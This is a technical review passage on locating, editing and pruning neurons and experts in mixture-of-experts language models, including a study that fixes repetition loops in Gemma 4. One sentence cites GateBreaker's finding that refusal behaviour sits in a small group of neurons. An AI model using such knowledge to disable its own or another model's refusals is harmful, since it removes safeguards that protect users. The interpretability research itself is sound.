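If routing follows only content, copied routing should make the model no more faithful to the document than random routing changes that replace equally many experts, and experts chosen from the new pairs should lose most of their steering effect. If routing helps to produce faithfulness, copied routing should increase it more than the random changes do, and the chosen experts should still steer the model.

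The random changes would also test the explanation for drift. If they weaken steering as much as the vector's own routing changes do, the harm comes from general disruption. The routing changes might help only in combination with the steered hidden states. Free routing would then outperform fixed routing even though copied routing had no effect by itself.

The runs with fixed or copied routing combine routing weights from one run with hidden states from another, which does not happen in normal operation. Researchers should therefore repeat these runs, copying only the choice of experts and letting the model recalculate the routing weights.

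## Single neurons and groups of neurons across experts

Editing neurons can change one part of an expert without changing the rest, but a developer first has to find the right neurons among millions. Researchers usually score every neuron on sample text and group the highest-scoring ones, whichever experts they belong to. Most of the evidence about such groups concerns subjects, such as mathematics or Chinese, rather than behaviours, such as refusing a request.

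### Scoring and editing a neuron

A developer can set a neuron's activation to zero, scale it up or down, or fix it at a chosen value. The edit affects only tokens that the router sends to that neuron's expert, so editing a group of neurons spread over many experts changes different neurons for different tokens.

The size of an activation is a poor score by itself because it is partly arbitrary. Doubling a neuron's row of $W_{\text{up}}$ doubles its activation, and halving its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ exactly cancels the effect. The model behaves as before, but the neuron appears twice as active. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem with a score called RAMP (routing-aware magnitude profiling), which includes the length of the neuron's output direction and the expert's routing weight:

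$$I_{e,i}(D) = \lVert d_{e,i} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big[g_e(t)\,h_{e,i}(t)\big]^2}$$

Here $D$ is a collection of text, $t$ runs over its tokens, and $h_{e,i}$ and $d_{e,i}$ are the activation and output direction of neuron $i$ in expert $e$. On each token, $g_e\,|h_{e,i}|\,\lVert d_{e,i} \rVert$ is how far the layer's output would move if the neuron were set to zero. Squaring gives extra weight to strong responses. For example, with output directions of length 1, a neuron that contributes 1 on each of three tokens would score 1.73, and one that contributes 1.8 on a single token would score 1.8.

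RAMP ignores the direction of a contribution, so two neurons that always cancel each other out can both score highly. RAMP also measures the disturbance to one layer's output rather than the effect on the model's answer. For whole experts, Engmann and colleagues found that these two quantities were only weakly related in most layers.

### Whether subjects have their own neurons

Zhou and colleagues calculated RAMP scores for six models on nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of ordinary text and one of multiple-choice questions, and the ninth group was code. The team split each group's 128 documents into a discovery half and a validation half.

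For each half, they took the highest-scoring 6.25% of the routed neurons in every layer, or 6,144 of the 98,304 neurons per layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two random sets of this size would share 6.25% of their neurons. Sets from the two halves of the same group shared 58% to 74%, depending on the model, while sets from different groups shared 15% to 24%. With only the top 1% of neurons, the overlap was 51% to 68% within the same group and 8% to 13% between different groups.

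The format of the text mattered as well as its subject. Neuron sets from ordinary text and from multiple-choice questions in the same category shared 35% of their neurons, averaged over four set sizes and all six models. Sets from the two halves of a single group shared 61% for ordinary text and 67% for multiple-choice questions. A developer who uses exam questions to look for medical neurons will therefore find many that matter less in a medical conversation.

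The sets also overlap too much for each to be specific to one subject. At a selection rate of 6.25%, on average 60% to 72% of a set's neurons also belonged to at least one other group's set.

### Separating neurons from their experts

Some of this pattern could come from the router's choice of experts alone. If the router sends most code to a few experts, the highest-scoring neurons for code will tend to be in those experts, and two samples of code will share neurons even if neurons are selected at random within each expert. The selected neurons were concentrated in some experts. When 6.25% of neurons were selected, the tenth of experts with the most selected neurons held 42% to 74% of a set.

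To allow for this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap to expect if each expert kept its number of selected neurons but those neurons were drawn at random:

$$O_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_e \frac{c_e\,c'_e}{N}$$

Here $k$ is the size of each set, $N$ is the number of neurons per expert, and $c_e$ and $c'_e$ are the numbers of neurons selected from expert $e$ in the two halves. Suppose a layer has two experts with 100 neurons each, and each half's set contains 45 neurons from the first expert and five from the second. The expected overlap is 41%, compared with 25% if the 50 neurons came from anywhere in the layer.

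The real overlap exceeded this baseline by 22 to 40 percentage points. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap was 66%, against an expected 38%. The two halves therefore share particular neurons as well as experts. But this could happen if each expert had a few strong neurons that score highly on every subject, so the comparison does not show that the neurons are specific to one subject.

The team's other test addresses that possibility. If subjects differed only in routing, each expert's neurons would rank in the same order for every subject, and each subject's set would take some number of neurons from the top of that ranking. In each expert, two sets would then share as many neurons as whichever set has fewer there. This gives the maximum possible overlap, which the table compares with the measured overlap, in percent. The last two columns repeat the measurement after dividing each neuron's score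 by the square root of the number of tokens its expert received, so that experts with more tokens have no advantage.

| Model | Same group | Different groups | Ceiling for different groups | Same group, per token | Different groups, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66 | 16 | 29 | 49 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66 | 20 | 31 | 52 | 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66 | 19 | 30 | 50 | 23 |
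| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70 | 19 | 32 | 60 | 27 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58 | 15 | 49 | 55 | 16 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 74 | 24 | 40 | 64 | 27 |

The overlap between different groups was below the ceiling in every model, so the ranking within experts changes with the text. The size of the change is less clear, because a new sample of text from the same group also reorders the neurons. In five of the models, the overlap between different groups was 56% to 63% of its ceiling. The overlap between halves of the same group must have been at least 66% to 74% of its ceiling, since no ceiling can exceed 100%. The difference may therefore be modest at this set size. It is larger in Qwen1.5-MoE (31% against at least 58%). It is also larger at 1% selection, where the overlap in the six models was 20% to 44% of the ceiling for different groups and at least 51% to 68% for halves of the same group.

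In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two subjects could share at most 29% of their neurons on average, given how each subject's neurons are distributed over experts. So the choice of experts accounts for much of the separation between subjects in this model. In Qwen1.5-MoE, where the ceiling is 49%, more of the separation comes from the choice of neurons within experts.

The per-token scores also support this. Removing the advantage of experts that receive more tokens reduced the gap between same-group and different-group overlap from 50 to 28 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only from 43 to 40 in Qwen1.5-MoE.

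Differences in vocabulary do not explain most of the gap. When the team counted only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that appeared in every half of every group, 74% to 91% of the gap remained. The same token therefore engages different neurons in different contexts.

Zhou and colleagues also examined how exclusive neurons, those that belong to only one group's set, are distributed across experts. They called an expert enriched for a group if the group had a significantly larger share of the expert's exclusive neurons than of the layer's. Between 13% and 23% of experts were enriched for a given group, and they held 66% to 83% of its exclusive neurons. The team used the same text to identify these experts and to measure their share, so that share partly follows from the definition.

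Routing on the validation half provides an independent check. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the enriched experts received 40% of expert selections on text from their own group and 14% on text from other groups. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the figures were 27% and 23%. A subject's neuron group and the experts the router favours for that subject therefore overlap substantially in some models and only slightly in others.

### What removing the neurons shows

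These comparisons show which neurons are active on a subject, but not whether the model's performance on it depends on them. To find out, Zhou and colleagues took the highest-scoring 10% of neurons for one group of text, set them to zero throughout the model, and tested the model on the same subject. In Qwen3-30B-A3B this removes about 472,000 neurons. For comparison, they removed a random 10% of the neurons in every layer.

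The table shows scores in percent. HumanEval tests programming, GSM8K tests school mathematics, C-Eval is a set of Chinese exams, and HellaSwag tests whether the model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage.

| Test and model | Intact | Random 10% removed | Top 10% for ordinary text removed | Top 10% for multiple choice removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87 | 84 | 0 | – |
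| HumanEval, OLMoE | 37 | 21 | 0 | – |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97 | 97 | 1 | 1 |
| C-Eval, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83 | 81 | 30 | 27 |
| C-Eval, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 84 | 83 | 77 | 37 |
| HellaSwag, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78 | 75 | 34 | 38 |
| HellaSwag, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83 | 81 | 77 | 69 |

Across all six models, removing the matching neurons did more damage than removing random ones in 94 of 96 comparisons. Both exceptions were on medical questions in Qwen1.5-MoE, where removal raised the score. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions and scored lower than it would have by always answering "yes". Removing neurons changed its most common answer to one that happened to be right more often.

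The experiment shows that the models need these neurons for the subject, but not that the neurons serve only that subject, because the team did not test the model on mathematics or Chinese after removing its code neurons. Many of the neurons in a set also score highly on other groups of text, so removing them probably harms performance on other subjects too. A model that could no longer write coherent text would also score zero on programming or mathematics.

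Random removal is a weak control for this purpose. RAMP selects the neurons that contribute most to the layer's output, so removing the same number of random neurons has a much smaller effect. Removing the top 10% for a different subject would be a better control. Results from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B provide some indirect evidence of selectivity. Removing the top neurons for ordinary Chinese text lowered its C-Eval score by only seven points, while removing those for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it by 47. Removing strongly contributing neurons therefore does not always disable that model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, both removals reduced the C-Eval score almost to the level of guessing.

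An earlier study, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025), did test neurons from one task on another. It scored neurons by how strongly they promote the tokens in the model's own answer, the same idea behind the direct logit attribution that Herbst and colleagues applied to experts. The team selected neurons on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of school science questions, and masked them by setting their contributions to zero. Accuracy fell much faster than with random masking. Masking the ARC neurons lowered accuracy on both tasks, but masking the GSM8K neurons had little effect on ARC. The team attributes this difference to ARC requiring a wider range of abilities, whereas GSM8K mainly requires arithmetic.

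The asymmetry may also come from the number of neurons removed. Ying and colleagues added a neuron to a task's set if it passed the threshold on any token of any answer. At their standard threshold, this selected 3.2% of all neurons in gpt-oss-20b for ARC and 1.6% for GSM8K. If the masks had these sizes, the ARC mask removed twice as many neurons as the GSM8K mask. The paper is also unclear about which model produced the main result. Ying and colleagues attribute it to GPT-OSS in the text but name a version of Llama-3-8B, a dense model, in the figure caption.

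Their main score also omits one of the two signals that SwiGLU multiplies to produce an activation. When the omitted signal is negative, the score has the wrong sign, so a neuron that suppresses a token appears to promote it. A version with both signals gave similar estimates of how many neurons each task uses (correlation 0.93), but it may not have selected the same neurons.

### Neurons in shared experts

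Some of the neurons that matter most may be in shared experts, which no change to the router's selection can reach. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, studied how three MoE models complete simple facts, such as the capital of Canada. Their method, cross-level attribution, assigns credit to layers, experts and neurons on the same scale. It reads a prediction from the residual stream before and after adding a component's contribution and takes the difference in log-probability:

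$$\mathcal{I} = \log p(w \mid u + g_e v) - \log p(w \mid u)$$

Here $w$ is the correct next token, $v$ is the component's output, and $u$ is the residual stream before $v$ is added. Unlike RAMP, this score has a sign and is calculated for a particular answer, but it doesn't account for what later layers do with $v$.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, about 75% of the 100 highest-scoring neurons were in shared experts. The imbalance is smaller than this figure suggests, because half of the neurons that run on any token are in shared experts. Each layer's shared expert has 5,632 neurons, as many as the four routed experts that run on a token combined. Routing weights also shrink the routed neurons' contributions, because this model does not rescale the weights to add up to one. Among the top 300 neurons, 38% were in routed experts, up from about 25% among the top 100.

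Different kinds of facts relied on different neurons within the shared experts. The important neurons for capitals and for languages typically overlapped by less than 5%, while facts about different countries' capitals often relied on the same neurons. Switching off a shared expert to change one kind of fact would therefore also remove the neurons for many other kinds. Editing a group of neurons might avoid this, but Li and colleagues did not try it.

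Ying and colleagues found a similar concentration in other models. They called an expert a key expert for a task if it contained at least one high-scoring neuron on 60% or more of the questions. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 25% of the key experts for GSM8K were shared experts. Among the experts that were key for all three of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, 91% were shared experts. Shared experts qualify more often partly because they run on every token and so have more chances to pass the threshold.

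Li and colleagues blocked whole routed experts, choosing the ten that the router selected most often for each kind of fact. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking. For capital cities, this score fell from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 1.00 to 0.76 in OLMoE and from 1.00 to 0.93 in Mixtral. The abstract reports the OLMoE result as a 76% drop, but the measured drop is 24%. For people's birthplaces, the score in Qwen1.5-MoE fell only from 0.85 to 0.81.

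The paper concludes that deeper models with shared experts withstand such failures better. The results cannot separate the effect of depth from that of shared experts, because the three models differ in many ways and the paper includes no random experts for comparison. The experiments also do not test the neuron scores, because blocking an expert removes all its neurons, whatever their scores.

### How stable the groups are

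A list of neurons is more useful if it remains valid after further training. Zhou and colleagues tracked neuron scores across checkpoints (saved versions) of three open model families, OLMoE, OpenMoE and Instella. They compared successive checkpoints by rank correlation, which is 1 if every neuron keeps its rank. For comparison, they also ranked the experts by the sum of their neurons' scores.

| Stage | Model | Neuron ranking | Expert ranking |
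|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | OLMoE | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Pre-training | OpenMoE | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| Post-training | OLMoE | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Post-training | Instella | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The changes during pre-training accumulate. In OLMoE, the neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34. The rankings also changed when routing barely did. On discovery text, there were 240 cases in OLMoE in which at most 5% of the routing load shifted between experts but the neuron ranking correlation was below 0.90. Of these, 209 met both conditions again on validation text.

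Expert rankings would be steadier than neuron rankings even if neurons changed at random, because adding up 1,024 neuron scores averages out many of the changes. The contrast therefore does not show that experts have stable functions. Post-training also uses much less text than pre-training does between checkpoints, which are about 150 billion tokens apart in OLMoE.

Most of the change in post-training happened during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. The neuron correlation across that step was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. For later steps, the median correlations were above 0.99. A developer could probably reuse a list of neurons from a fine-tuned model in a later version trained on human preferences, but should repeat the search after fine-tuning a base model.

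The separation between subjects appeared early in OLMoE's training and persisted even as the neurons in the sets changed. After 20 billion tokens, sets from the same group shared 71% of their neurons, while sets from different groups shared 21%. The gap stayed between 48 and 52 percentage points for the rest of training.

### Pruning by neuron or by expert

Pruning offers a direct comparison between neurons and experts as units, although for a different purpose. Zhou and colleagues used RAMP scores to decide which neurons to delete permanently, with two ways of combining the scores from several subjects:

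$$S^{L}_{e,i} = \sum_{d} I_{e,i}(D_d), \qquad S^{D}_{e,i} = \max_{d}\, \frac{I_{e,i}(D_d)}{\sum_{e',i'} I_{e',i'}(D_d)}$$

RAMPr-L keeps the neurons with the highest total score. RAMPr-D divides each score by the layer's total for that subject, then takes each neuron's largest value across subjects, so it keeps neurons that matter a lot to any one subject. For pruning, the team added finance and law to the nine groups of text. They compared both methods with REAP, which deletes the experts whose weighted outputs are smallest on average. The table shows average scores on 11 tests.

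| Model and share kept | Full model | REAP (experts) | RAMPr-L (neurons) | RAMPr-D (neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 75% | 74.7 | 69.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50% | 78.5 | 60.8 | 52.7 | 40.2 |

On GLM-4.7-Flash, RAMPr-D beat REAP by 2.91 points, mainly because it did better on knowledge tests such as MMLU (69.4 against 61.6) and the Chinese test CMMLU (68.1 against 55.4). By another measure, the average share of the original score kept on 13 tests, the two methods were nearly equal, at 95.6% and 95.7%. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, REAP clearly beat both neuron methods.

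REAP and RAMPr also used different text to choose what to delete. REAP's published models relied on general text and code, while RAMPr used 11 groups that included Chinese and multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of its lead on CMMLU and MMLU. Rerunning RAMPr-L on Qwen3-30B-A3B with only the five groups of ordinary text raised the score on the programming test MBPP from 4% to 67% with the same number of neurons.

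Deleting neurons also shrinks the experts that each token uses. After RAMPr-L removed half of Qwen3's neurons, each token used an estimated 66% of its original routed parameters. After REAP removed half of the experts, each token still used eight full-sized experts. Keeping the experts full-sized may have helped REAP on that model.

Whole-expert pruning and neuron-level pruning can keep mostly the same neurons. At a 50% budget, the best possible choice of whole experts would include 76% to 89% of the neurons that RAMPr-L keeps and 68% to 83% of those that RAMPr-D keeps. The rest are in experts that whole-expert pruning would have to delete.

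If a pruning method preserves a model's abilities, that is weak evidence that the neurons it keeps are good for steering. Pruning succeeds when the model behaves as before, so the method has to identify neurons that make little difference. Steering requires neurons that can be used to change one behaviour in a chosen direction without affecting the others. Removing the high-scoring neurons that RAMPr protects reduced programming and mathematics scores to almost nothing, which is far from a controlled change.

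RAMP also lacks the information needed for steering. A neuron that contributes strongly to both honest and dishonest answers would get a high score and survive pruning, but editing it would not favour either. To find neurons for steering, a developer would have to compare signed contributions between examples that share a subject but differ in the behaviour. Behaviours may have their own compact neuron groups. Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2026) found in *GateBreaker* that refusal was concentrated in a small group of neurons within a few experts.

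### Whether the neurons in a group work together

Most of these methods score each neuron separately and then apply a cut-off, so the neurons in a group may not work together. For example, a method could select one code neuron because it responds to brackets and another because it responds to import statements, even if the two are never active on the same token.

Neurons are coordinated, in a sense that matters for interventions, if the effect of one depends on what the others do. Neurons in the same layer run in parallel and don't receive each other's output, so they can interact only through later layers, which receive the sum of their contributions. A neuron in an earlier layer can also directly affect one in a later layer by changing its activation or the routing to its expert.

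Routing limits how often neurons in different experts can combine. If Qwen3-30B-A3B chose its eight experts at random, two given experts in a layer would run on the same token about 0.3% of the time. If two experts each ran independently on 30% of code tokens, they would run together on 9% of them. Experts that serve the same subject will run together more often than average for this reason alone, so co-activation by itself is not evidence of coordination.

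A better test compares joint and separate removal. Let $\Delta(A)$ be the change in the log-probability of a chosen answer when a developer switches off set $A$. For two parts of a group, the interaction is

$$J(A,B) = \Delta(A \cup B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

If $J$ is zero, the effects of removing the two parts add up. Suppose that removing either part lowers the log-probability by 1. If removing both lowers it by 5, $J$ is −3, and each part was compensating for the loss of the other. If removing both lowers it by only 1, $J$ is +1, as it would be if the parts were successive steps in a process that fails when either is missing. Zhou and colleagues removed each set all at once, so their results cannot distinguish these cases from addition.

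An interaction alone would not show coordination, because unrelated parts of a model also interact. When Xu and colleagues replaced several experts at once, the combined effect was not the sum of the separate effects. The test needs comparison groups in which each neuron matches one in the real group, with the same expert and a similar score, but was selected for a different subject. Only a clearly stronger interaction in the real group would indicate coordination. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it cannot fall below zero, so the effects of large removals will seem to overlap. Repeating the test with the later layers' routing held fixed would show whether the interaction depends on a change of experts.

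Researchers could also test for a direct link between layers by switching off the group's neurons in early layers and checking whether its neurons in later layers lose more activation than the comparison neurons do. They would then restore the later neurons to their original activations. If the behaviour returns, the early neurons were acting through the later ones.

Li and colleagues intervened similarly on attention heads, the separate units within an attention block. Suppressing one head in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE reduced the average routing probability of the top four experts by 54% and the mean reciprocal rank by 29%. Forcing one expert in layer 20 to run restored performance to 85% of its original value. If the head was still suppressed, this reversed about half of the drop.

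The paper does not report suppressing other heads or forcing other experts for comparison. One of the links it traces runs from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21, which is impossible while a model processes a single token. Neurons would need a similar kind of test, but this experiment is not strong evidence of coordination.

A group of neurons can be useful for steering without being coordinated. If the neurons act independently, a developer can edit some of them and expect a proportionate share of the effect. If they are coordinated, editing half of them may do nothing because the other half compensates, or may have the full effect because disrupting any part of the process stops it. A developer can't tell which of these will happen from the neurons' individual scores alone.

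## Comparing neurons and experts on the same behaviour

The pruning results of Zhou and colleagues do not show whether neurons or experts control a behaviour better. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) came closest to making this comparison in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, where they tried to stop Google's Gemma 4 models from repeating themselves. They edited neurons in three dense models (E2B, E4B and 31B) and whole experts in the family's MoE model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B.

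### The loops and how the team measured them

The Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck in a loop when a user asks for a long factual list, such as every episode of a television series. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short phrase until it runs out of tokens, while in a soft loop it keeps numbering the list but repeats the same answer. In one list of the 88 constellations, E2B got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" 41 times.

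The team used eight list prompts to develop the edits. Each model answered every prompt with eight random seeds, both with and without written reasoning before the answer, producing 128 outputs per model of up to 1,536 tokens each.

A program then checked the outputs for loops. It counted a tight loop if an output ended with the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row, and a soft loop if four consecutive lines were identical apart from numbering and capitalization. Reviewers who did not know the program's results checked 81 outputs. They agreed with the program on 36 of the 41 loops it had flagged and found eight it had missed.

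### How the team chose neurons and experts

For each model, the team recorded one output that looped. They zeroed the attention or feed-forward output of each layer in turn and measured how the probability of the next token in the loop changed. In the dense models, they then scored every neuron in the candidate layers:

$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\,\frac{\partial \log p(t \mid x_{\le p})}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

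Here $a_n(p)$ is the neuron's activation at position $p$, and $t$ is the loop token. The score estimates how much the log-probability of the loop token would change if this activation were zero, so a negative score means the neuron promotes the loop.

In the MoE model, the team instead compared how often the router selected each expert inside the loop and before it. The three experts they eventually chose were selected for less than 6% of tokens before the loop and more than 60% inside it. However, the recorded loop was 209 tokens long and repeated every 11 tokens, so it contained the same phrase 19 times. An expert that runs on seven of those 11 tokens would be selected 64% of the time whether or not it helps to cause loops. The neuron ranking also estimates an effect, while the expert ranking records use. Engmann and colleagues found that use is a poor guide to effects on individual tokens.

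The neuron rankings were also unstable when the team repeated them on six looping outputs each from E4B and 31B. Between outputs from the same prompt, the rank correlation averaged only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B, and the top 100 neurons overlapped by 10% and 21%, respectively. The layer with the strongest effect on the loop token was never the layer the team had edited.

The team therefore used the rankings only to suggest candidates, and chose among them by generating complete answers. This mattered for E2B's constellation loop, where the model gave the next token a probability of almost 1. Zeroing the feed-forward output of layer 13 or layer 15 reduced this probability to below 0.02, but the most useful neuron was in layer 10, and zeroing that neuron at the same position changed the probability by less than 0.0001. Lazaridis and colleagues found it by trying edits in layers 8 to 20, and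 suggest that its small effect adds up over hundreds of tokens.

### The edits and their results

In E2B, the team multiplied one neuron's output by −0.8 and another's by 3. In E4B, they zeroed three of the model's 430,080 neurons.

One experiment in 31B zeroed 1,062 neurons in a single layer, combining the 1,000 highest-ranked for a prompt about the series *Firefly* with the top 100 for one about *The Wire* (38 were in both lists). Zeroing only neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left 9 to 11 of 13 loops in place, so the *Firefly* and *The Wire* loops seem to depend on partly different neurons.

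The intervention on the MoE model zeroed three of its 3,840 experts, two in layer 21 and one in layer 22. It acted after routing, so the router did not replace them with other experts.

After settling on the edits, the team tested them on new seeds and six new prompts. Four prompts were rewordings of development prompts, and the other two asked for US states and chemical elements. Each version of each model produced 96 outputs. As a control, the team applied five random edits per model, with the same number of units, layers and operations as the chosen edit.

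| Model | Units edited | Development loops (of 128) | Held-out loops (of 96) | Held-out loops with random units (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |
| 26B-A4B (MoE) | 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |

The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the loop rate fell by 16.7 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 25.0), and 31B, where it fell by 10.4 points (4.2 to 16.7). In the MoE model, it fell by 3.1 points (interval from a 3.1-point rise to a 9.4-point fall). The loop rate with the chosen expert mask was within the range of the five random masks, both with and without written reasoning, and slightly above their average.

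These intervals treat outputs from the same prompt as independent. When the team resampled the prompts as well as the seeds, the interval for every individual model included zero. The neuron results are therefore stronger evidence of an effect on these prompts than of an effect on list-making in general.

The study's title refers to a simpler edit to E2B that only reverses the sign of the layer-10 neuron. This edit removed all 13 development loops. It also stopped five of the six held-out loops but caused three new ones, leaving four. The number of answers that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81.

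Answers can get worse even when a model loops less. The two-neuron edit reduced the average share of correct items in E2B's held-out lists from 80% to 70%. In tests with longer token limits and three loop-prone prompts, the number of finished answers out of 48 fell after the edit from 14 to 9 for the MoE model and from 16 to 10 for 31B. Both models looped less but more often kept correcting themselves until they ran out of tokens.

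### Why this does not show that neurons are better

The study intervened on experts in the MoE model and on neurons in the other models, so it cannot separate the effect of the unit from the effect of the model. Even among the models where it edited neurons, the held-out loop rate fell by 5 points in E2B and 17 in E4B, and the number of neurons edited ranged from 2 to 1,062. The weak result in the MoE model could therefore reflect how that model produces loops, rather than a limitation of intervening on experts.

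The test was also too small to reveal much about the MoE model, whose original loop rate was 9.4%. With 96 independent outputs per version, a standard test would detect a true halving of that rate only about a quarter of the time.

Neurons had two other advantages in this comparison. The team could reverse or amplify neurons as well as zero them, but the only expert edits it published were masks. In E2B, zeroing the three strongest loop-promoting neurons in layer 10 left 4 of 13 loops, while reversing one of those neurons left none. The team also searched 13 layers of E2B for neuron edits, but published only five expert masks for 26B-A4B.

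The random controls have different weaknesses for neurons and experts. Three random neurons in a layer of 10,240 probably do very little, so the E4B control shows that the choice of neurons matters, but not that the chosen neurons do more than an equally large disturbance would. The chosen experts ran on far more of the recorded loop than an average expert, which runs on about 6% of tokens, so masking them probably disturbed loops more than the random masks did. It still did not stop more loops.

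The team edited neurons in the MoE model only in the shared network, which runs on every token. Removing 100 of these neurons reduced accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test by 34 points when the model wrote out its reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, whose fine-tuning study used the same model, the shared network has 2,112 neurons per layer and each routed expert has 704. Masking three routed experts therefore removes as many neurons as masking one whole shared network, but only on tokens for which the router selects those experts. The loss shows that the shared network is risky to edit, but not what would happen if the team edited neurons inside the routed experts, which would be the direct comparison.

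### Comparisons within a single MoE model

Two other studies each tested several kinds of unit on the same behaviour in the same MoE model, but neither tested neurons. One of them, *RouteVerify*, used nine MoE models that classified a step in a written solution as correct or incorrect. The researchers replaced the router logits, the combined output of the experts or the full residual stream with values recorded on a different solution.

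They measured the margin $M$, which is the log-probability of the answer "incorrect" minus that of "correct", averaged over the tokens in each answer. For each solution, they compared the effect of inserting states from an erroneous step $E$ with that of inserting states from a correct step $C$:

$$D = M(x \leftarrow E) - M(x \leftarrow C)$$

If the replacement only disrupts the model, it should affect both terms about equally, so $D$ should be near zero. If the inserted state carries information about correctness, $D$ should be positive. The table gives $D$ for three of the models, with the state replaced in one layer.

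| Model | Router logits | Output of the experts | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.007 | 0.052 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | −0.006 | 0.119 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.006 | 0.044 | 0.20 |

$D$ was reliably positive for the residual stream in eight of the nine models, for the experts' output in five and for the router logits in none. Replacing the logits in every layer gave a reliably positive result only in gpt-oss-20b.

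The residual stream has an unfair advantage because it also carries the results of attention and of earlier layers. The researchers consider router logits and expert output the most comparable pair, since both affect only what the experts add to it. Between these two, changing the experts' output transferred information about correctness better than changing which experts run and with what weights.

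In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) compared a layer's full MoE output with the contribution of single experts. They gave the model the start of a factual statement and added noise to the words that name its subject, which weakened the model's preference for the true answer over a false one. They then restored one component to its value in the noise-free run and measured how much of the score gap between the two answers returned. They used 128 facts to choose the layer and the expert, and 128 others to test them.

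In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, restoring the full MoE output increased the gap by 0.90, and restoring one expert increased it by 0.46. Restoring that expert increased the gap by 0.40 more than restoring other experts active in the same layer on the same prompt, and by 0.46 more than restoring experts with similar routing weights. Scaling the restored contributions to the same length reduced this second advantage to 0.19, so more than half of it came from the size of the change.

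In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than other active experts, but the pair the router chose beat randomly sampled pairs by 0.30. The best unit of intervention may therefore differ between MoE models. Lu and colleagues kept the routing fixed and measured the recovery of a damaged answer, so their results may not carry over to steering.

A direct comparison of neurons and experts on one behaviour in one MoE model still seems to be missing.

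### Equal search effort

Every expert is a group of neurons, so with fixed routing and an unlimited search, the best neuron group would always do at least as well as the best expert. The useful comparison is how well each unit works on new prompts after the same limited search.

Equal effort means that each unit gets the same looping examples for ranking and the same number of candidate edits to test with complete answers. It also means ranking all units in the same way. This is possible because the first-order estimate for zeroing an expert is the sum of the estimates for its neurons:

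$$\Delta_e = \sum_i \Delta_{e,i}$$

One set of gradients can therefore rank both neurons and experts using the same kind of estimate, although the estimates may still be poor.

The number of candidates matters because the best result is partly luck. Suppose a model normally loops in 10 of 128 outputs, and a researcher tests edits that change the wording of its answers but not its tendency to loop. On average, the best of five such edits will loop in between six and seven outputs, and the best of 40 in about four. If one unit gets 40 attempts and the other gets five, the unit with 40 will look better in development even when both are useless.

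### Equal disturbance

The size of the disturbance depends on how neurons are edited as well as how many are edited. Suppose each of the 704 neurons in an expert makes an equally large contribution in a direction perpendicular to the others. Zeroing $n$ neurons then moves the layer's output by a distance proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, and reversing their signs moves it twice as far, so reversing 176 neurons causes as large a change as zeroing all 704.

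One way to match edits is by the length of the change relative to the residual stream. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports this ratio for steering vectors in dense models, because the same coefficient can produce a large change in one layer and a small one in another.

But two changes of equal length can have very different effects on the model's output. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match steering vectors by how much they change predictions on neutral text:

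$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] \approx \tfrac12\,c^2\,v^{\top}Fv$$

Here $c$ is the strength of the edit, $v$ is its direction, and the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction. Luo and colleagues used only neutral prompts to adjust each vector's strength until $\kappa$ was between 0.09 and 0.11, so they could not tune the strength to improve the target behaviour.

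The approximation means that doubling a small edit roughly quadruples $\kappa$. It can fail when an edit to the router changes which experts run. Router edits also vary widely in how much they disturb the model. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that giving the selected experts equal weights in Gemma 4 26B-A4B raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by 34%, while selecting experts at random raised it by 2,436%. These increases correspond to 0.30 and 3.23 nats of loss.

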